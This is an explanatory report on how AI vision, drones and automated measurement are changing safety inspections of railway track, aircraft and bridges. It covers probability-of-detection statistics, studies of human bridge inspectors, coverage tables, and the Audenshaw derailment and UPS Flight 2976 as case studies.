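# Keeping Human Oversight Competent After AI Takes Over Safety Inspections

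## How safety inspections work and what AI now does in them

A safety inspection is a planned examination of equipment or a structure to find damage or wear before it causes an accident. Railway staff walk or drive along the track looking for broken rails and loose fastenings. Aircraft mechanics examine fuselages after lightning strikes and pass small cameras into engines to check the turbine blades. Bridge engineers look for cracks, rust and crumbling concrete. People still do much of this work by eye, but owners of railways, aircraft and bridges now use lasers, cameras, drones and artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of it. The AI is mostly image recognition software, which has learned from many labelled pictures to pick out a crack or a missing bolt in a new one.

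People still take part in inspections, but often as reviewers who judge the images, measurements or alerts a machine has produced, rather than as inspectors who examine the track, aircraft or structure itself.

### Searching and deciding

Visual inspection has two steps: searching the object for anything unusual, and deciding whether each finding is a defect. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, describes these as the most complex parts of the task, and searching as the part people are least likely to do well. Suppose an aircraft panel has 20 cracks. The inspector sees 16 of them but mistakes four of those for harmless scratches. The report then lists 12 cracks and omits eight, four because of the search and four because of wrong decisions. Better lighting helps the search, while training and clear accept-or-reject criteria help the decision.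 A machine can take over one step and leave the other to a person. In airport baggage screening, for instance, automation may help search the X-ray image while an officer still decides about the bag.

Inspecting an item has four possible outcomes. The inspection can report a real defect (a hit), fail to report one (a miss), report a defect that isn't there (a false alarm), or correctly pass a sound item. The last is the most common because defects are usually rare. Prevalence is the share of inspected items or images that contain a real defect. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection reports a defect of a given type and size when it is present.

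The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 images. The two columns differ only in prevalence. In both, the POD is 80 per cent and the system raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the sound images.

| | Prevalence 1 in 100 | Prevalence 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a real defect | 100 | 10 |
| Hits | 80 | 8 |
| Misses | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 198 | 200 |
| Flagged images (hits plus false alarms) | 278 | 208 |
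| Share of flagged images with a real defect | 29% | 4% |

The AI system flags images that may show a defect. It performs equally well in both columns, but the reviewer's work is quite different. At the lower prevalence, only one flagged image in 26 shows a real defect. A reviewer who checked the unflagged images would look through nearly 4,900 for every defect the system missed.

Adjusting the software cannot eliminate both missed defects and false alarms at once. Image-recognition systems typically give each image a score, and the owner chooses the score above which the system flags it. Lowering this threshold catches some defects the system would otherwise miss but adds false alarms. See and colleagues report that human inspectors in manufacturing miss defects much more often than they report defects that do not exist. A machine on a sensitive setting tends to err the other way. Network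 Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, acknowledged in *Visual Track Inspection* that automated visual inspection alone can generate too many reports at the sensitivity the company wants.

A POD figure also means little without a flaw size. ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, uses the symbol a<sub>p</sub> for the flaw size that an examination can detect with probability p. Engineers estimate that size from a limited number of trials, so the true value may be larger, and a<sub>p/c</sub> gives an upper bound on it at confidence level c. If a crack test has an a<sub>90/95</sub> of 3 millimetres, its users can be 95 per cent confident that it detects a 3-millimetre crack at least 90 per cent of the time. ASTM warns that an examination that detects one flaw size with a given probability may still miss a larger flaw.

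These quantities let an owner compare a human inspector with a machine on equal terms. The Federal Railroad Administration (2017), the US rail safety regulator, used them to compare visual inspection from a road-rail vehicle with automated track measurement, because a railway cannot work out the best mix of inspection methods without accurate probabilities of detection for each.

### Railway track

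Railways use track geometry measurement systems (TGMS) to measure the position and shape of the rails from a moving vehicle. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) lists the main quantities: gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how straight they are), cross-level (the difference in their heights) and profile (how level they are). A computer compares each measurement with a limit and reports the places where the measurement exceeds it. The system does not need to recognise objects in images to do this.

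AI vision classifies what appears in images, such as whether a clip is present or missing, so the regulator lists machine-learning inspection of track components as a separate technology. The industry's language is looser. The Association of American Railroads' *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), a fact sheet about geometry measurement, has a heading on how visual inspections "complement AI", perhaps a slip for ATI (automated track inspection). Buyers need to know which technology they are being offered, because rails can be within every geometry limit even where fastenings are missing.

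All of the largest US railroads use some form of track geometry measurement system (TGMS). Some mount it on ordinary trains, which transmit the data wirelessly with little human involvement. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration held that TGMS "is not a substitute for visual track inspections". In December 2025 it nevertheless granted a waiver that lets railroads inspect by eye once a week instead of twice if they also measure track geometry at least monthly (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). A qualified person must review the measurements, and staff must verify each defect at the track.

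Network Rail's Plain Line Pattern Recognition system (PLPR) photographs plain line, which is track without switches or crossings. *The future of continuously-welded track inspection is here* (Network Rail, 2012) describes the original equipment as seven line-scan cameras aimed at the rails and the space between them, four 3D cameras and two thermal cameras, working at up to 125 miles per hour. Machine-vision software processed the images and combined them with position and geometry data. An inspector on the train then analysed the results, and reports went to the maintenance teams. The fleet later grew to five trains, which took one image for every 0.8 millimetres of track. Network Rail used them to find missing fasteners, ineffective rail clamps and excess ballast. The software matches patterns, and Network Rail still listed fully automated analysis with algorithms or neural networks as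 a research need after PLPR had begun to replace patrols.

Those patrols were a "basic visual inspection" on foot. PLPR has replaced them, according to *Report 10/2025 Audenshaw* (2025), in which Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated a derailment on a bridge. On that category of line, a PLPR train runs every four weeks and a supervisor still inspects by eye every 16 weeks. An engineer also inspected the track on the bridge every two years.

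The replacement has never applied to all track. Network Rail's *Management of Basic Visual Inspection* (2015), a standard the company has since superseded, kept human inspection for switches and crossings, jointed track, buffer stops, several types of fastening, and track that staff had painted white as a precaution against hot weather. White paint does little to hinder a patroller, so its inclusion suggests how closely such a system depends on the track looking as its designers expected.

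### Aircraft, engines and bridges

Several airlines and maintenance companies now use drones to photograph the outside of aircraft. Delta announced in *Industry first* that the US aviation regulator had accepted its plan to inspect aircraft with camera drones, initially after lightning strikes. The drone flies around the aircraft without manual control. Trained technicians and inspectors then evaluate the photographs before the aircraft returns to service.

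Delta's maintenance team looks at every photograph its drones take, according to Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution*, and the airline was not ready to discuss any use of AI. Mainblades, which supplies the drones, has software that classifies types of damage, and some customers use it to shorten their viewing time. Mainblades' chief executive, Dejan Borota, still called the work "a manual review", at 20 to 30 seconds per photograph. At that rate, his example of 800 photographs would take about four and a half to seven hours.

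Delta says a drone can photograph a large aircraft in less than two hours, compared with about 16 hours for a manual inspection. The drone figure leaves out the time people spend reviewing the photographs, although they can start while the drone is flying. Delta's other figure, decisions up to 82 per cent faster, is probably the better guide to the time saved, but it describes the best case.

Donecle, another drone maker, wants AI to do more than assist technicians. Its chief executive, Matthieu Claybrough, told Aviation Week that in a later phase AI would remove the easy images, perhaps 500 out of 1,000, and a technician would see only the rest. He did not expect fully qualified AI that could complete an inspection task until around 2028. Singapore's aviation authority had already authorised drone inspections but had received no request to use AI in them.

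In more recent announcements, drone use is expanding, but AI does not make the final decision. In 2024, the Swiss regulator approved Jet Aviation, a business-aircraft services company, to make general visual inspections using images. Jet Aviation (2026) launched its drone and AI service in the United States in May, but only for non-regulated inspections. *Jet Aviation launches drone/AI inspection tech* (Asian Aviation, 2026) gives pre-purchase checks, insurance cases and warranty cases as examples. Japan Airlines was testing drones in September (Cardoso, *Japão testa drones autônomos para inspeção de aviões*, 2026) and may eventually also use them for lightning-strike and paint inspections (Aviation Week, *JAL Begins Testing Donecle Drones For Aircraft Inspections*, 2026).

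Technicians inspect the inside of an engine with a borescope, a slender camera that reaches parts they could otherwise examine only by taking the engine apart. Engine makers now use AI to help analyse the images. RTX (2026), the parent company of the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney, announced in July that it had acquired software that analyses borescope video and helps inspectors with their assessments. Pratt & Whitney has used it on one airliner engine, the V2500, and completed pilot tests on two other engines, one civil and one military. The software adapts to inspectors' feedback. RTX promises greater accuracy but does not report how often the software misses defects or raises false alarms.

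GE Aerospace's Blade Inspection Tool does a more limited job. Its AI-enabled camera counts and indexes the turbine blades as they rotate into view, so that technicians can compare and measure them (Stowe, 2025, *Safe at Home and in the Air*). Technicians decide whether a blade is serviceable.

The bridge system is less established. A team at The Hong Kong Polytechnic University has deployed it on 11 local bridges, according to TheStructuralEngineer.info. Drones photograph the surface, and a neural network identifies cracks. Ground-penetrating radar locates the steel bars inside the concrete and possible corrosion around them, while thermal imaging reveals separating layers. The system grades its results on a five-point scale to help people diagnose damage and rank repairs. The researchers designed it to replace traditional visual inspection but were still exploring its regular use with government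 departments.

The team reports that inspection takes half the time and that overall accuracy has reached 80 per cent. The accuracy figure is hard to use because it can combine detected defects with correctly passed items and does not show how many of the errors are misses. If 1 in 100 items were defective, a system that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate and would miss every defect.

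### Three degrees of change

Automation can change an inspection regime to three different degrees. In the smallest change, the machine supplements inspectors, who keep doing everything they did before. US railroads did this when they voluntarily ran geometry measurements on top of all the legally required visual inspections. In a larger change, people review the machine's output instead of examining the object, as Delta's technicians do. In the largest, a machine replaces an inspection that people used to make, as PLPR did with track patrols.

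Real arrangements often replace only part of human inspection. PLPR replaced one layer of inspection and left the supervisors' layer in place. The US waiver replaces some of the weekly visual inspections and keeps the rest. Donecle's proposal to filter out easy photographs would nominally keep human review, but nobody would look at half of the photographs, so for those it would be replacement. A useful test of any proposed change is whether a person would still have a chance to find each type of defect.

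Some factory research supports combining people and machines in inspections. See and colleagues cite a 1983 study of jet-engine roller bearings in which neither unaided people nor full automation detected visual defects effectively, and a 1993 study in which people, sensors and computers together typically did better than any of them alone. Machines have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's software would do by itself. They are still a reason to test the combination as well as its parts.

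### What automation offers

One of the main attractions of automated inspection is that it can be done often. The Association of American Railroads points out that sensors on locomotives or boxcars can inspect hundreds of thousands of track miles a year with less need to halt traffic. Repeated passes can make up for a mediocre detector. If each pass has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a given defect, and the passes are independent, the chance that four passes all miss it is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 per cent. This calculation fails when the passes share the same weakness, because a system that cannot detect some type of failure will miss it on every run. Machines also don't always inspect more often than people. The US waiver requires one automated geometry run a month and one human visual inspection a week.

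Machines also measure more consistently. A geometry system applies the same limits on every run, and it measures the track under the weight of a train, which an inspector on foot cannot do. The Federal Railroad Administration says TGMS finds small changes quickly, and often early in their development. Stored data lets engineers compare one run with the next and return to old images after an accident, as RAIB did with pictures taken nine days before the Audenshaw derailment.

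The Association of American Railroads cites a test in which automated inspection identified 200 times more defects than visual inspection, but it does not name the test or the types of defect. This figure needs more caution because it compares counts rather than probabilities of detection (POD), and a measuring system will naturally report far more of the deviations it measures than visual inspection will. The association accepts that people are better at inspecting vegetation and turnouts, where one track divides from another.

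The argument from workers' safety is easier to accept. Drones spare technicians from working at height. Track inspectors risk falls when they walk the line and collisions at road crossings when they drive along it. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) highlights the death of a track worker hit by a train in Hertfordshire in March 2026. But keeping people away from moving trains pushes inspection into the night, when lamps cast shadows and defects are harder to see, as Network Rail admits. A fair trial of a camera train on a line inspected at night would compare it with a patroller carrying a lamp.

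### The skill that people lose

The main difficulty predates AI vision. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers of automated systems, mainly industrial plants, automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, including taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who no longer runs the process loses the practice needed to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on skills from years of manual work, which their successors will lack. Monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment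 in training.

Bainbridge was reasoning from process control, which is an imperfect comparison with inspection. Reviewers of bridge photographs seldom have to act within seconds, which makes the problem milder, but they get worse feedback. An operator who misjudges a control action can often watch the process respond, whereas a missed crack may give no sign for months. AI that learns from inspectors also depends on their skill. Pratt & Whitney's software, for example, improves with inspectors' feedback, so it needs inspectors who can judge damage well. If they learned to recognise damage by searching for it themselves, a company that ends the searching will eventually run short of people who can correct the software.

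## Measuring what human inspectors find before replacing them

Before an owner replaces human inspectors with a machine, it needs to know what share of defects those inspectors find. A system that detects 70 per cent of cracks is an improvement only if the inspectors detect fewer. Owners seldom know how many their inspectors detect. US guidelines cover how bridge inspectors train and qualify, but the inspectors' actual ability to find defects in the field "is unknown", according to *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking* (2020). Owners may know just as little about the replacement. Connor and Capa Salinas (2025), in *Development of an Integrated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Validation Center*, found no standard tests of drones for bridge inspection, which leaves agencies to rely on vendors' claims.

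A company can go years without an accident while its inspectors miss many defects, so a good safety record cannot replace measuring what they find. The University at Buffalo (1998) noted that small cracks in aircraft had led to a catastrophic crash only twice in recent aviation history, although even veteran mechanics sometimes overlooked them.

### How many cracks bridge inspectors find

Purdue University in Indiana has run one of the few experiments that directly measure what human inspectors find. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes a steel frame that imitates a two-span highway bridge, with test specimens hanging about 25 feet (7.6 metres) above the ground. Inspectors worked from a bouncing lift, with a wooden deck shading the steel and braces in their way. The painted part of the course had 147 specimens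 and 70 cracks, between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long (13 to 137 millimetres). The cracks represented fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated traffic loads.

Thirty working inspectors from state and federal agencies and private firms examined the painted specimens at close range, taking just over four hours on average. They found an average of 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65 per cent. The best inspector found 60 and the worst found 22. They raised an average of 90 false alarms, ranging from 14 to 268. That count includes "possible" cracks marked for further testing, because the owner would have to pay for the follow-up. Inspectors who raised more false alarms did not find more cracks, so caution alone does not explain the differences between inspectors.

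Longer cracks were easier to find. Inspectors detected 46 per cent of cracks between half an inch and one inch long, and 91 per cent of those over five inches. From all 2,100 results (30 inspectors and 70 cracks), the team estimated that a crack has a 50 per cent chance of detection at 1 inch and a 90 per cent chance at 5½ inches. The longest crack on the course was slightly shorter than 5½ inches, and the results varied too much for the team to put a 95 per cent confidence limit on that estimate. Three inspectors were no more likely to find long cracks than short ones. Excluding them lowers the 5½-inch estimate to 4½ inches, but an owner who employs such inspectors should include their results.

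Whether inspectors found a crack depended on much more than its length. All 30 inspectors missed a 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld, while 23 of them found the shortest crack on the course, which was at a rivet hole. In the team's statistical model, cracks at rivet holes were about 16 percentage points more likely to be found than the other two types, whatever their length.

The inspectors' backgrounds explained little of the difference in their performance. The best and worst inspectors' detection rates were 55 percentage points apart, but in the model, ten more years of experience lowered the chance of finding a crack by only about 2 points, and an extra hour of inspection raised it by about 4. Every inspector could read the smallest print on the eye test. In a further analysis, *Human factors affecting visual inspection of fatigue cracking in steel bridges*, Campbell, Connor and colleagues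 (2020) concluded that personal characteristics and working conditions accounted for only a small part of the variation in detection or false alarms.

An owner therefore cannot work out a baseline from its inspectors' certificates or years of service. Campbell and colleagues recommend a practical test for every inspector after training. One pass mark they discuss is finding 70 per cent of all cracks, which the average inspector in their study would not meet.

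The type of inspection matters as much as the inspector. Eleven of the participants first looked at the frame from the ground, as they might on a routine visit, and found 4 per cent of the cracks. Some of the cracks were impossible to see from there. A drone that replaces a look from the ground has a much easier standard to meet than one that replaces a close examination. The same 11 people found 11 per cent of the cracks in specimens of weathering steel, which is left unpainted. However, rust had gradually covered the cracks in these specimens in a way that traffic on a real bridge would have prevented.

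### The same cracks seen from a drone

The frame also made it possible to compare drone inspection with close inspection on the same cracks. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Augmented Bridge Inspection Feasibility Study*, Dorafshan, Maguire and colleagues (2017) had four bridge inspectors examine parts of the frame with a small camera drone. Because the inspectors covered different amounts of the frame, the third column of the table weights the hands-on average for each group of specimens by the number of cracks in that group.

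| Drone inspection | Cracks found | Hands-on average, same specimens | Share of reports that were real cracks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 of 20 (50%) | 63% | 13% | 125 min |
| Second | 22 of 38 (58%) | 64% | 46% | 199 min |
| Third | 20 of 42 (48%) | 66% | 27% | 145 min |
| Fourth | 12 of 20 (60%) | 63% | 15% | 201 min |

All four drone inspections fell below the hands-on average, though Dorafshan and colleagues called the accuracy comparable. On one row of welded plates, two of the four drone inspectors found none of the five cracks, while people inspecting at close range found 57 per cent. Individuals differ so much that four inspections can neither prove nor rule out a loss of accuracy. The drone also did not reliably save time. The four inspectors took between 35 and 103 minutes to inspect the first row of girders with it, compared with an average of 45 minutes by hand.

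Nineteen other bridge inspectors later reviewed the drone videos at a desk, which is closer to the job that AI inspection leaves to people. Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues again found that crack detection was comparable but that hands-on inspection was more accurate (*Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks*, 2021). Campbell's dissertation on the same experiments, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, reports large differences between individuals in the drone inspections too.

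An earlier trial in the 2017 study suggests that desk review can reduce false reports but miss cracks that a live search finds. An inspector searched the specimens through the drone's live picture, then went through the saved images. On the girders, the live search found 64 per cent of the cracks and the review found 61 per cent, while the share of reports that were false fell from 89 to 72 per cent. On 20 welded plates, however, detection fell from 75 per cent to zero. The drone had saved no pictures of three of those plates. An inspector can ask for another angle during a live flight, but not when reviewing saved images.

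The drone may perform even worse in the field than these results suggest. When the team flew the same model at a bridge in service in Idaho, gusts kept it at least 75 centimetres from the steel. In the laboratory, it had needed to come within about 25 centimetres to show a crack. Its photographs of two known fatigue cracks in Idaho showed the marker lines that earlier inspectors had drawn around them, but not the cracks themselves.

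### Ratings that differ and areas that go unexamined

In a broader experiment on ordinary bridge inspection, the US Federal Highway Administration had 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carry out ten tasks on seven bridges (*Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*, 2001). Six of the tasks were routine inspections, in which inspectors rate the condition of the deck, the structure that carries it and the supports below from 0 to 9. Different inspectors gave the same part as many as five different ratings. The agency estimated that 68 per cent of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95 per cent within two.

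If two competent inspectors can differ by two or three points, a machine's agreement with one inspector's report is weak evidence that the machine is right. Testing a machine against an existing report is nonetheless a common shortcut.

Two more tasks were in-depth inspections, in which inspectors used a lift to get close to the steel. On one bridge, the researchers had planted a crack-like mark at a weld and removed the head of a rivet. Of 42 inspectors, three reported the mark and two reported the missing rivet head, although all 42 noted that the paint was failing. On the other bridge, inspectors reported crack-like marks at welds in 12 of 304 opportunities, or 3.9 per cent. They raised false alarms on only 0.6 per cent of the sound weld areas.

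The 3.9 per cent figure is often cited without the caveat that the marks were probably not cracks. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* explains that the researchers later tested the marks with dye and magnetic particles and got no response. Some inspectors may have looked at them and rightly moved on. The loose bolts on the same bridge are better evidence because they were real defects, with nuts at least 4 millimetres away from the plates they should have been pressing on. Inspectors reported them in 31 of 128 chances, or 24 per cent.

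Part of the trouble was that inspectors did not look everywhere. They had two hours for this second bridge and used 64 minutes on average. Only 56 per cent examined more than three-quarters of the welds at the side-bracing connections, and 58 per cent used a flashlight. A machine that photographs every connection could do better even if it recognised cracks no better than a person does. Cheaper remedies, such as a checklist and a good lamp, might achieve some of the same gain, and an owner should try them before crediting all of it to automation.

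### Building a baseline

An owner should first decide which defects to test by listing the types that the machine would take over and the size at which each becomes dangerous. Campbell and colleagues point out that a 1-inch crack in a critical weld can matter more than a 3-inch crack in a less important place, so a single detection rate for all cracks hides how often inspectors find the dangerous ones.

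The owner next needs specimens with known defects, and retired equipment is one source. In a project funded by the US aviation regulator, the University at Buffalo and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, asked 11 expert inspectors to find cracks on an out-of-service Boeing 737. Such tests are particularly useful to aircraft owners because visual inspection is their most common and cheapest method but, according to DTDHandbook's *Visual Inspection*, the least reliable for the crack sizes it can detect. A real aircraft has realistic surfaces and awkward access, while a purpose-built frame like Purdue's gives the owner more control over the number and size of the defects. With either, someone should use a second method before the trial to confirm that each defect is real.

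The set should contain more sound specimens than defective ones, and defects ranging in size from those people usually miss to those they usually find. The number of defects needed depends on how certain the owner wants to be, and is even harder to determine when testing AI. The participants should be the people who normally do the work, with their normal tools and time. At Purdue, every inspector received the same written instructions, saw the specimens in the same order and signed an agreement not to discuss the course with other inspectors.

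For each inspector, the owner then records every hit, miss and false alarm. Dividing the structure into fixed areas beforehand, as FHWA did with 174 areas of weld, lets the owner calculate a false-alarm rate as well as a detection rate. Inspectors' estimates of defect size are also worth recording. Purdue's inspectors underestimated cracks on the girders by an average of 0.37 inches and overestimated those on the welded plates by 0.51 inches.

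The last step is to fit a curve that relates POD to defect size. A common model uses the odds of detection, p/(1 − p), where p is the POD and a is the length of the crack:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub> ln a

Software fits b<sub>0</sub> and b<sub>1</sub> to the hits and misses. In the invented example below, eight inspectors search for 20 cracks, five of each length, which gives 40 chances to find a crack of each length. A machine then makes eight passes over the same specimens.

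| Crack length | Found by inspectors | Found by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 8 of 40 (20%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| 20 mm | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| 40 mm | 32 of 40 (80%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| 60 mm | 36 of 40 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| All cracks | 96 of 160 (60%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| False alarms per 100 sound areas | 5 | 12 |

The inspectors' odds at the four lengths are 0.25, 1, 4 and 9. These exactly match the curve's odds of (a/20)<sup>2</sup>, which real data would never do. The curve gives a 50 per cent length of 20 millimetres and a 90 per cent length of 60 millimetres. It also gives estimates for untested lengths. At 30 millimetres, the odds are 2.25, so the POD is 2.25/3.25, or 69 per cent.

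The machine finds more cracks overall, but it misses a quarter of the 60-millimetre cracks, while the inspectors miss a tenth. If a 60-millimetre crack is dangerous and a 10-millimetre crack can wait until the next inspection, replacing the inspectors on the basis of the overall figure would make the bridge less safe. The 40 chances to find a crack at each length come from only five cracks, so they provide less information than 40 separate cracks would, and any confidence limit has to allow for this.

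### What the test leaves out

A baseline from a trial can overstate the share of defects that inspectors find in normal work, because they know someone is checking their work and they meet far more defects than usual. People may search less well when defects are rare. Most of the Purdue participants had seen very few real fatigue cracks in their careers, but the course had 70 for them to find in an afternoon.

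A trial can also be unfair to human inspectors if it gives them no credit for finding faults that nobody planned to test. Before one of FHWA's in-depth inspections, only 5 per cent of the inspectors named collision damage as something they would expect on such a bridge. Seven of the 42 then reported some, including scrapes that suggested a tall vehicle had struck a girder, and none of those seven had predicted it. Most inspectors did not report the damage, but a crack-detection system would have had no category for it, and a trial that counted only cracks would not have shown that replacing the inspectors meant losing those seven reports.

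Past records can partly make up for this. An owner can go through several years of inspection reports and repair orders, pick out the faults that inspectors reported without being sent to look for them, and ask whether the new system would have reported each one. The list will be incomplete, since it contains only what people noticed and wrote down, but it gives the owner real cases to raise with the vendor.

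## Finding the failures that an inspection system cannot see

A probability of detection (POD) applies only to the types of defect included in the test that measured it. A camera system could find 95 per cent of missing rail clips but be unable to detect a broken screw. The owner therefore needs to check the system's coverage (the types of failure it can detect) as well as its detection rates. This should happen before any inspectors are withdrawn, because afterwards a gap may be discovered only through an accident.

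### Drawing up a coverage table

The check is a table in which each row describes one way the track, aircraft or bridge can fail. The owner can collect these from repair records, accident reports, manufacturers' letters and repair staff. A failure that develops in stages needs a row for each stage, because a crack inside a part, a clean break and a part that has fallen out look different and leave different amounts of time to act.

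Each column is an inspection method. In each cell, the owner notes whether the method can detect that failure at that stage, and whether it raises an alert or only records an image in which a person might notice the failure. The owner then crosses out the method it plans to withdraw and looks for rows where no remaining method would find the failure in time.

The table below does this for the track on a railway bridge in Audenshaw, near Manchester, where a freight train derailed on 6 September 2024. The rails rested on long hardwood timbers instead of sleepers and ballast. Clips held the rails to iron plates, and two screws held each plate to the timber, with steel packing between them to set the height. The entries follow the findings in RAIB's full investigation report, *Derailment of a freight train at Audenshaw, Greater Manchester* (2025).

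| Failure and stage | Geometry measurement, every 4 weeks | Camera train (PLPR), every 4 weeks | Supervisor's inspection, every 16 weeks | Check with a hand tool, not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip missing or partly out | No | Yes, with an alert | Yes | Not needed |
| Screw cracked below the surface | No | No | No | No |
| Screw broken, head still in place | No | No | No | Usually |
| Screw broken, head or packing displaced | No | Visible in the images, but no alert | Yes, if the supervisor notices | Yes |
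| Several screws broken, rails spreading | Yes, but perhaps too late | No | Partly, by measuring without a train on the track | Yes |

The required inspections covered missing clips well, but none of them could find a cracked screw, or a broken one whose head had stayed in its hole. A hand tool was the only reliable way to find a broken screw, and Network Rail's rules did not require anyone to use one. Even a hand tool might miss some, because some of the broken heads had wedged so tightly that investigators needed a spanner to remove them. RAIB had noted the same difficulty after a derailment at Sheffield station in 2020.

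The interval between inspections matters a great deal when a method detects a failure only at a late stage. Suppose damage becomes visible 20 days before it becomes dangerous. If inspections take place every 28 days, there is a 71 per cent chance (20/28) that one falls within those 20 days, and it could still miss the damage. Inspecting every 10 days would give two chances to detect it.

When no method covers a row, the owner can sometimes change the design or replace the part on a schedule instead of adding another inspection. RAIB describes it as good engineering practice to design a part under repeated load to last indefinitely if nobody is going to inspect it or replace it periodically. Clean inspection reports do not make it safe to leave the row empty.

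### The Audenshaw derailment

The train was carrying stone in 24 wagons of about 100 tonnes each. It was crossing the bridge at 21 miles per hour, below the limit of 30, when the rails spread apart under the 11th wagon and its right-hand wheels dropped between them. Nine wagons derailed. Track workers under the bridge heard the noise and got clear, and nobody was injured. The line stayed closed for about eight weeks.

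The screws had failed from fatigue. Passing wheels pushed the rails outwards and bent the screws slightly each time, until they broke just below the top of the timber, where the plate hid the fracture. The forces were within Network Rail's limits, but those limits covered the largest forces the track must withstand, not the effect of many smaller ones. RAIB estimated that such screws would last 20 to 40 years with one train a day and two to four years with ten. The tonnage crossing the bridge had grown more than tenfold since 2015.

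Two automated systems, track geometry measurement and Network Rail's PLPR camera system, inspected the bridge on 28 August, nine days before the derailment. The rails were up to 19 millimetres too far apart, but the rules required a repair within 14 days only if they were more than 25 millimetres too far apart. PLPR flagged several ineffective clips around the middle and north end of the bridge, which the maintenance team had a month to deal with. The train derailed at the south end.

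Nobody had configured PLPR to report missing or displaced screws. Investigators could see both missing and raised screws in the photographs from that run. RAIB accepts that Network Rail might be able to configure PLPR to report them, but does not consider this a safe or reliable safeguard. A screw that has visibly moved has already broken, and it is very hard to predict how soon enough others will break to derail a train. If staff had been allowed a month to respond to such an alert, as they were for the clips, the alert of 28 August could have been too late.

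People missed the failure too. Besides making regular visual inspections, a supervisor was supposed to examine the bridge timbers in more detail once a year. The last detailed inspection, in June 2024, reported no broken screws and rated other components as good, but did not mention a bowed steel strip that had been there since 2020. Supervisors carried no tools for testing screws. They also could not rely on the rub marks that a loose plate leaves on softwood, because these timbers were hardwood and showed few marks.

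Audenshaw is closer than the other accident in this section to a case of automation replacing inspectors, because PLPR had replaced track patrols there, but RAIB does not list the replacement as a cause. A patroller could have noticed only screws or packing that had already moved, and PLPR's photographs can show no more than that.

A partly completed maintenance plan from 2007 complicates this comparison, because it gave the patroller a weekly job of tightening the rail fastenings and wedges on the bridge. RAIB does not connect this job with the accident, and the fastenings may have been clips rather than screws. Still, an owner that wants to replace a patrol should ask what manual work patrollers do as well as what they look at, since a camera replaces only the visual check.

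### Earlier failures that went unrecorded

When RAIB cut the timbers open, it found the buried ends of older screws that had broken in the same way as the ones that failed in 2024. Two of the plates had at least three earlier screw failures. In December 2020, staff examining the bridge structure had photographed broken screws at the place where the derailment later began. RAIB judged that the track was close to derailing a train then, and again in August 2023.

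Little of this reached anyone who could act on it. The bridge and track teams used separate databases, and there is no record that the track team received the bridge team's reports. A track supervisor mentioned shearing screws in August 2022 and wrote a year later that they had "again sheared off". A manager signed each report, but nobody investigated the cause. The supervisor who took over the track told RAIB they had not known about the repeated failures. By then, the track team had removed some old entries from a maintenance database it distrusted. Investigators later learned that some paper records were in filing cabinets in a shipping container.

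These records were especially important because a broken screw could look sound. The history of breakages was the best evidence available that inspecting by eye was not enough at this bridge. A supervisor who knew about three earlier failures would have had reason to test even sound-looking screws with a wrench, or to ask for a different design. Under Network Rail's own standard, supervisors were supposed to find the root cause of a repeat defect, but the track team just repaired each breakage. When clips kept working loose, staff also doubled the number of clips on each plate, which RAIB calculated would make the screws break sooner.

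After the derailment, Network Rail had staff examine similar track by hand. Of the 198 sites they had inspected by the end of February 2025, 12 had loose or broken screws, and one had 40 defective screws out of 360. A sample check like this is a good way to find out how much an empty row in the coverage table matters. It costs far less than testing every screw on the network, and it does not depend on the inspection method being questioned.

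Network Rail is also exploring whether cameras could detect movement in screws fitted with markers, to supplement its present inspections. Following work that began after the Sheffield derailment, it now requires staff to replace screws during some maintenance jobs on curves with a radius under 300 metres. The curve at Audenshaw has a radius of about 450 metres, so the requirement would not apply there.

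### UPS Flight 2976

Coverage also depends on what inspectors are told to look for. On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft lost its left engine during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into nearby buildings, killing three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Mechanics had inspected the engine mount by eye, so the accident is evidence about inspection scope, not AI.

The engine hung from the wing on a structure called a pylon. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs held a spherical bearing with a one-piece steel outer ring, called the race. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the race had split in two and that fatigue cracks had spread from a groove around its inside. Both lugs also had fatigue cracks, and both broke.

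Boeing, which had merged with the aircraft's original manufacturer, knew that the race could split. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* summarises a letter Boeing sent to airlines in February 2011, describing four such failures on three aircraft. Visual inspections of the mount, normally every 60 months, would include the bearing, and Boeing had updated its maintenance manual to tell mechanics to look for a race sticking out beyond the lugs. The letter recommended a bearing without the groove when an old one needed replacing, but did not prohibit fitting another of the old type. It also said that a failed bearing would not threaten the safety of a flight.

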